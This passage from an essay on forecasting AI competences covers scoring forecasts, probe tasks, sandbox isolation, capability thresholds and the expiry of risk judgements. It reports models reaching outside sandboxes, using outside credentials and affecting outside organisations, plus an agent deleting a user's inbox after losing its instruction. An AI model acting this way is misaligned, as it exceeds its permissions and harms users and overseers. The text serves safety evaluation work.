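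The last step is to score the forecasts. One common choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the competence appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A score with this property is called proper. The table illustrates the scoring with invented numbers.

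| Competence | Base rate | Forecast | Runs with it, out of 10 | Score of base rate | Score of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiders close a shelter | 90% | 95% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Seekers get over a closed barrier | 60% | 80% | 9 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Hiders shelter a new object in a probe task | 50% | 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Judges find an unlisted exploit | 30% | 70% | 2 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
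| Average | | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecaster improved on the base rate for three of the four competences but did no better overall, because one confident mistake cancelled the gains. Scoring against a base rate also gives little credit for trivial forecasts. In the first row, the forecaster was right about shelters in all ten runs but gained less than 0.01, because the base rate was already nearly right.

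A forecaster could still score well by following past frequencies without understanding them. To check for this, the researchers could ask for a second set of forecasts with one of the four conditions removed. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly suggest varying an open-ended system's settings, selection pressures and domains to find what reliably steers its outcomes. In the hide-and-seek example, the researchers might fix the boxes to the floor, shorten the agents' memory or cut the batch size. A forecaster who gives shelters a 95% chance in the ordinary game should give them a much lower chance when the boxes can't move. The forecaster should also be able to predict whether a smaller batch will prevent shelters altogether or only the strategies that come after them.

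## Using general forecasts in safety decisions

A developer who expects an agent to exploit flaws, but cannot say which ones, can still choose what to test, cut the agent off from outside systems, and decide in advance which results should trigger more safeguards. Some of these decisions require more knowledge of the agent's strategy than others.

### Choosing probe tasks

A probe task that gives only a yes-or-no answer is most informative when the forecast is uncertain. If a developer thinks a competence has a 50% chance of appearing, the answer removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty. At 95%, it removes about 0.2 nats on average. When a competence is almost sure to appear, the developer learns more from a test that shows what form it takes, such as a varied set of tasks with many ways to cheat.

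In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, partly to see how far it could automate research and development. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR had picked a sensible competence to test, but its tasks were not hard enough to set an upper bound. Using other evidence as well, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

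For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. In one, called Sunlight, the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. An agent can do well on such a task in ways the evaluator did not foresee, so the task suits a forecast that does not specify the agent's strategy. However, most of the evidence came from Anthropic, whose model METR was assessing.

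Evaluators also need time to build hard tests, and a general forecast lets them start before the model exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling rate for METR's time horizons. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can handle will quadruple in about seven months. An evaluator who waits for a model to pass the old tests before writing new ones will probably have them ready too late.

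### Isolating the environment

A probe can itself do harm if the agent can reach real systems. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests after Mythos 5 affected outside organisations during the institute's exercise. Unlike repairing a flaw, which requires finding it, closing a connection blocks every exploit that depends on it, including those nobody has thought of. The institute therefore did not have to predict which organisation a model would reach next, or how. The same reasoning applies to training, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing in both training and evaluations among its measures for blocking harmful actions.

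An environment that is meant to be isolated may not be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which a misconfiguration had left evaluations connected to the internet. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four. Suppose an environment has two barriers that each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail at once one time in 10,000, but if the same configuration mistake disables both, that could rise to one time in 100.

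Developers could check an environment for internet connections before training starts, using the kind of search Anthropic ran when it widened its search for incidents. Anthropic first scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Developers don't need to know what an agent would do with a connection to search for signs of one.

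An agent trained in isolation may eventually have to work in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in a rough simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, which stands in for reality. This test could expose many exploits without anyone having to predict them. For example, a seeker that surfs on boxes should fail in a simulator where agents can push themselves along only when their feet are on the ground. The test would not expose an exploit that works just as well in both simulators.

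They also propose a harder problem, "selective discovery", in which a search must find useful behaviour without ever trying dangerous behaviour. In the simplest version, an algorithm must discover as many new policies as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. A general forecast can supply the category of behaviour to avoid, but that may not be enough for the algorithm to recognise a policy in that category before running it.

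### Setting capability thresholds

A capability threshold commits a developer to act once a competence reaches a stated level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect capabilities advancing at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold applies whether AI writes code, designs experiments or does something new, so Anthropic did not need to predict how AI would contribute.

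Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is harder to establish. According to a news story on Webull, the company said that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were no longer picking up improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

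Much of the disagreement comes from the width of the estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Even if METR's baseline matches the one in the policy, the odds that the speed-up has passed two are close to even. If the relative uncertainty stays the same, a developer who acts only when the whole range is above two will wait until the central estimate is about 3.1, while one who acts as soon as the range includes two will act when it is about 1.3. A threshold should therefore specify both the level and how sure the developer must be that it has been passed.

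It also matters who can check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders can read METR's conclusions but cannot repeat much of the reasoning.

### Whether guidance goes out of date

All three uses assume that a forecast made today will still apply when the developer relies on it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who influences what others produce only indirectly. Despite their doubts about detailed prediction, they think designers might be able to use higher-level regularities. Among other things, they propose training a controller that takes an exact statement of the outcome a designer wants and chooses the incentives most likely to produce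 that outcome. They want researchers to study such control in representative, low-stakes systems.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, expect guidance to wear out. As agents acquire skills and change their environments, constraints that once suited them may stop working. Sheth and colleagues therefore want developers to keep renewing their guidance and to evaluate systems continuously, with tests that change as the systems do. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

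$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

where h(A) is the harm it would do and M<sub>t</sub> is an observer's predictive model at time t. The artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails if one future artifact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it.

This definition leaves out the worst case, in which the observer expects the later artifact to be safe and is wrong. Both estimates use the observer's model at time t, so an observer who calculated both would have advance warning about the later artifact. Unpredictability also does not imply danger by itself, since an agent could keep inventing new and harmless ways to stack boxes. Sheth and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment.

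The two positions differ on whether a link between incentives and outcomes will keep holding once it is found. Ecoffet and colleagues' controller would be little use if the link changed soon after training. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness is compatible with both views, because its novelty condition applies to an observer who stops learning and its learnability condition applies to one who keeps watching.

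The sandbox tests of Claude suggest that a kind of behaviour can persist even when its frequency changes. The newest models used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5, but they still did so in some scenarios, so a developer who kept the sandbox closed because models sometimes reach outside it would still have been right. Results from a few models from one company can't show whether this holds for open-ended training. To test this, researchers could freeze one forecaster early in an open-ended run, let another keep updating, and compare their scores later, ideally on forked copies of the run.

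One of Sheth and colleagues' examples shows that it also matters where a constraint is stored. An agent called OpenClaw had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, memory compression discarded the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. Continually rewriting the instruction might have helped, but so would a mail server that blocked deletions without the user's approval. A developer could have chosen the server safeguard knowing only that agents on long tasks lose instructions. Sheth and colleagues also recommend sandboxes and some rules that a system must never break, so their case for renewing constraints doesn't apply equally to all of them.

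One risk of updating thresholds is that a developer could loosen one when a model comes close to it. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change would at least let others judge whether the forecast had improved or the developer had lowered its standard.

### Exploits of one kind with different consequences

A hider that forces a ramp through a wall and a model that breaks into a company's systems are both exploiting flaws. A forecaster who predicted flaw exploitation would be right about both, although only the second harms anyone. If C is the competence and s is the strategy that expresses it, the expected harm is

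$$P(C)\sum_s P(s \mid C)\,h(s).$$

Suppose flaw exploitation has a 95% chance of appearing, 99% of its possible forms do one unit of harm each, and the remaining 1% do 10,000. The expected harm is about 96 units, nearly all of it from the rare forms. Raising the forecast from 95% to certainty increases the expected harm by only about 5%. If the forecast stays at 95% but the rare forms make up 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm falls to about 10 units. The developer's estimate of harm therefore depends mostly on how common the severe forms are, which the general forecast leaves out.

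The agent's behaviour may not be a good guide to harm either. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. These are reasonable measures of alignment, but a model that believes it is in a simulation might score low on knowing overreach and still damage a real company. The same actions could also harm outsiders from an open sandbox but not from a closed one.

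Developers can limit the harm an agent does by controlling what it can access, even without predicting its strategy. They can back up anything it can delete and withhold access to anything they could not restore. In its report, Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, grouping dangers by their consequences rather than by the competence behind them. A general forecast is most useful here when developers could tolerate the harm from the worst form of the predicted competence.

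### Judgements that rest on limited capability

In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

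A safety judgement of this kind includes a capability forecast, because the developer will keep using the models and building on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of being misaligned in a way that would make it try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. If the first figure rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. The risk rises even though the model's alignment and the safeguards are no worse, because they now have to prevent harm that the model was previously unlikely to be able to cause.

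METR published the review on October 20, about three months after the date it covered. Time horizons would have grown by nearly 80% in that time at the doubling rate METR reported in November. Time horizon is only a rough proxy for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and it may not grow smoothly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

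Earlier reviews show how often such judgements need renewing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also applied to future models within a stated scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating R&D. METR agreed with this conclusion because evidence from after the model's release indicated that it could not automate R&D, but thought Anthropic's report had not established the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

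A developer could give each judgement an expiry condition, such as a date or a score on a probe task, whichever comes first. The score would work only while the task was hard enough to register a change in the model's abilities. In June, METR's 38 hardest software tasks could not bound the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report.
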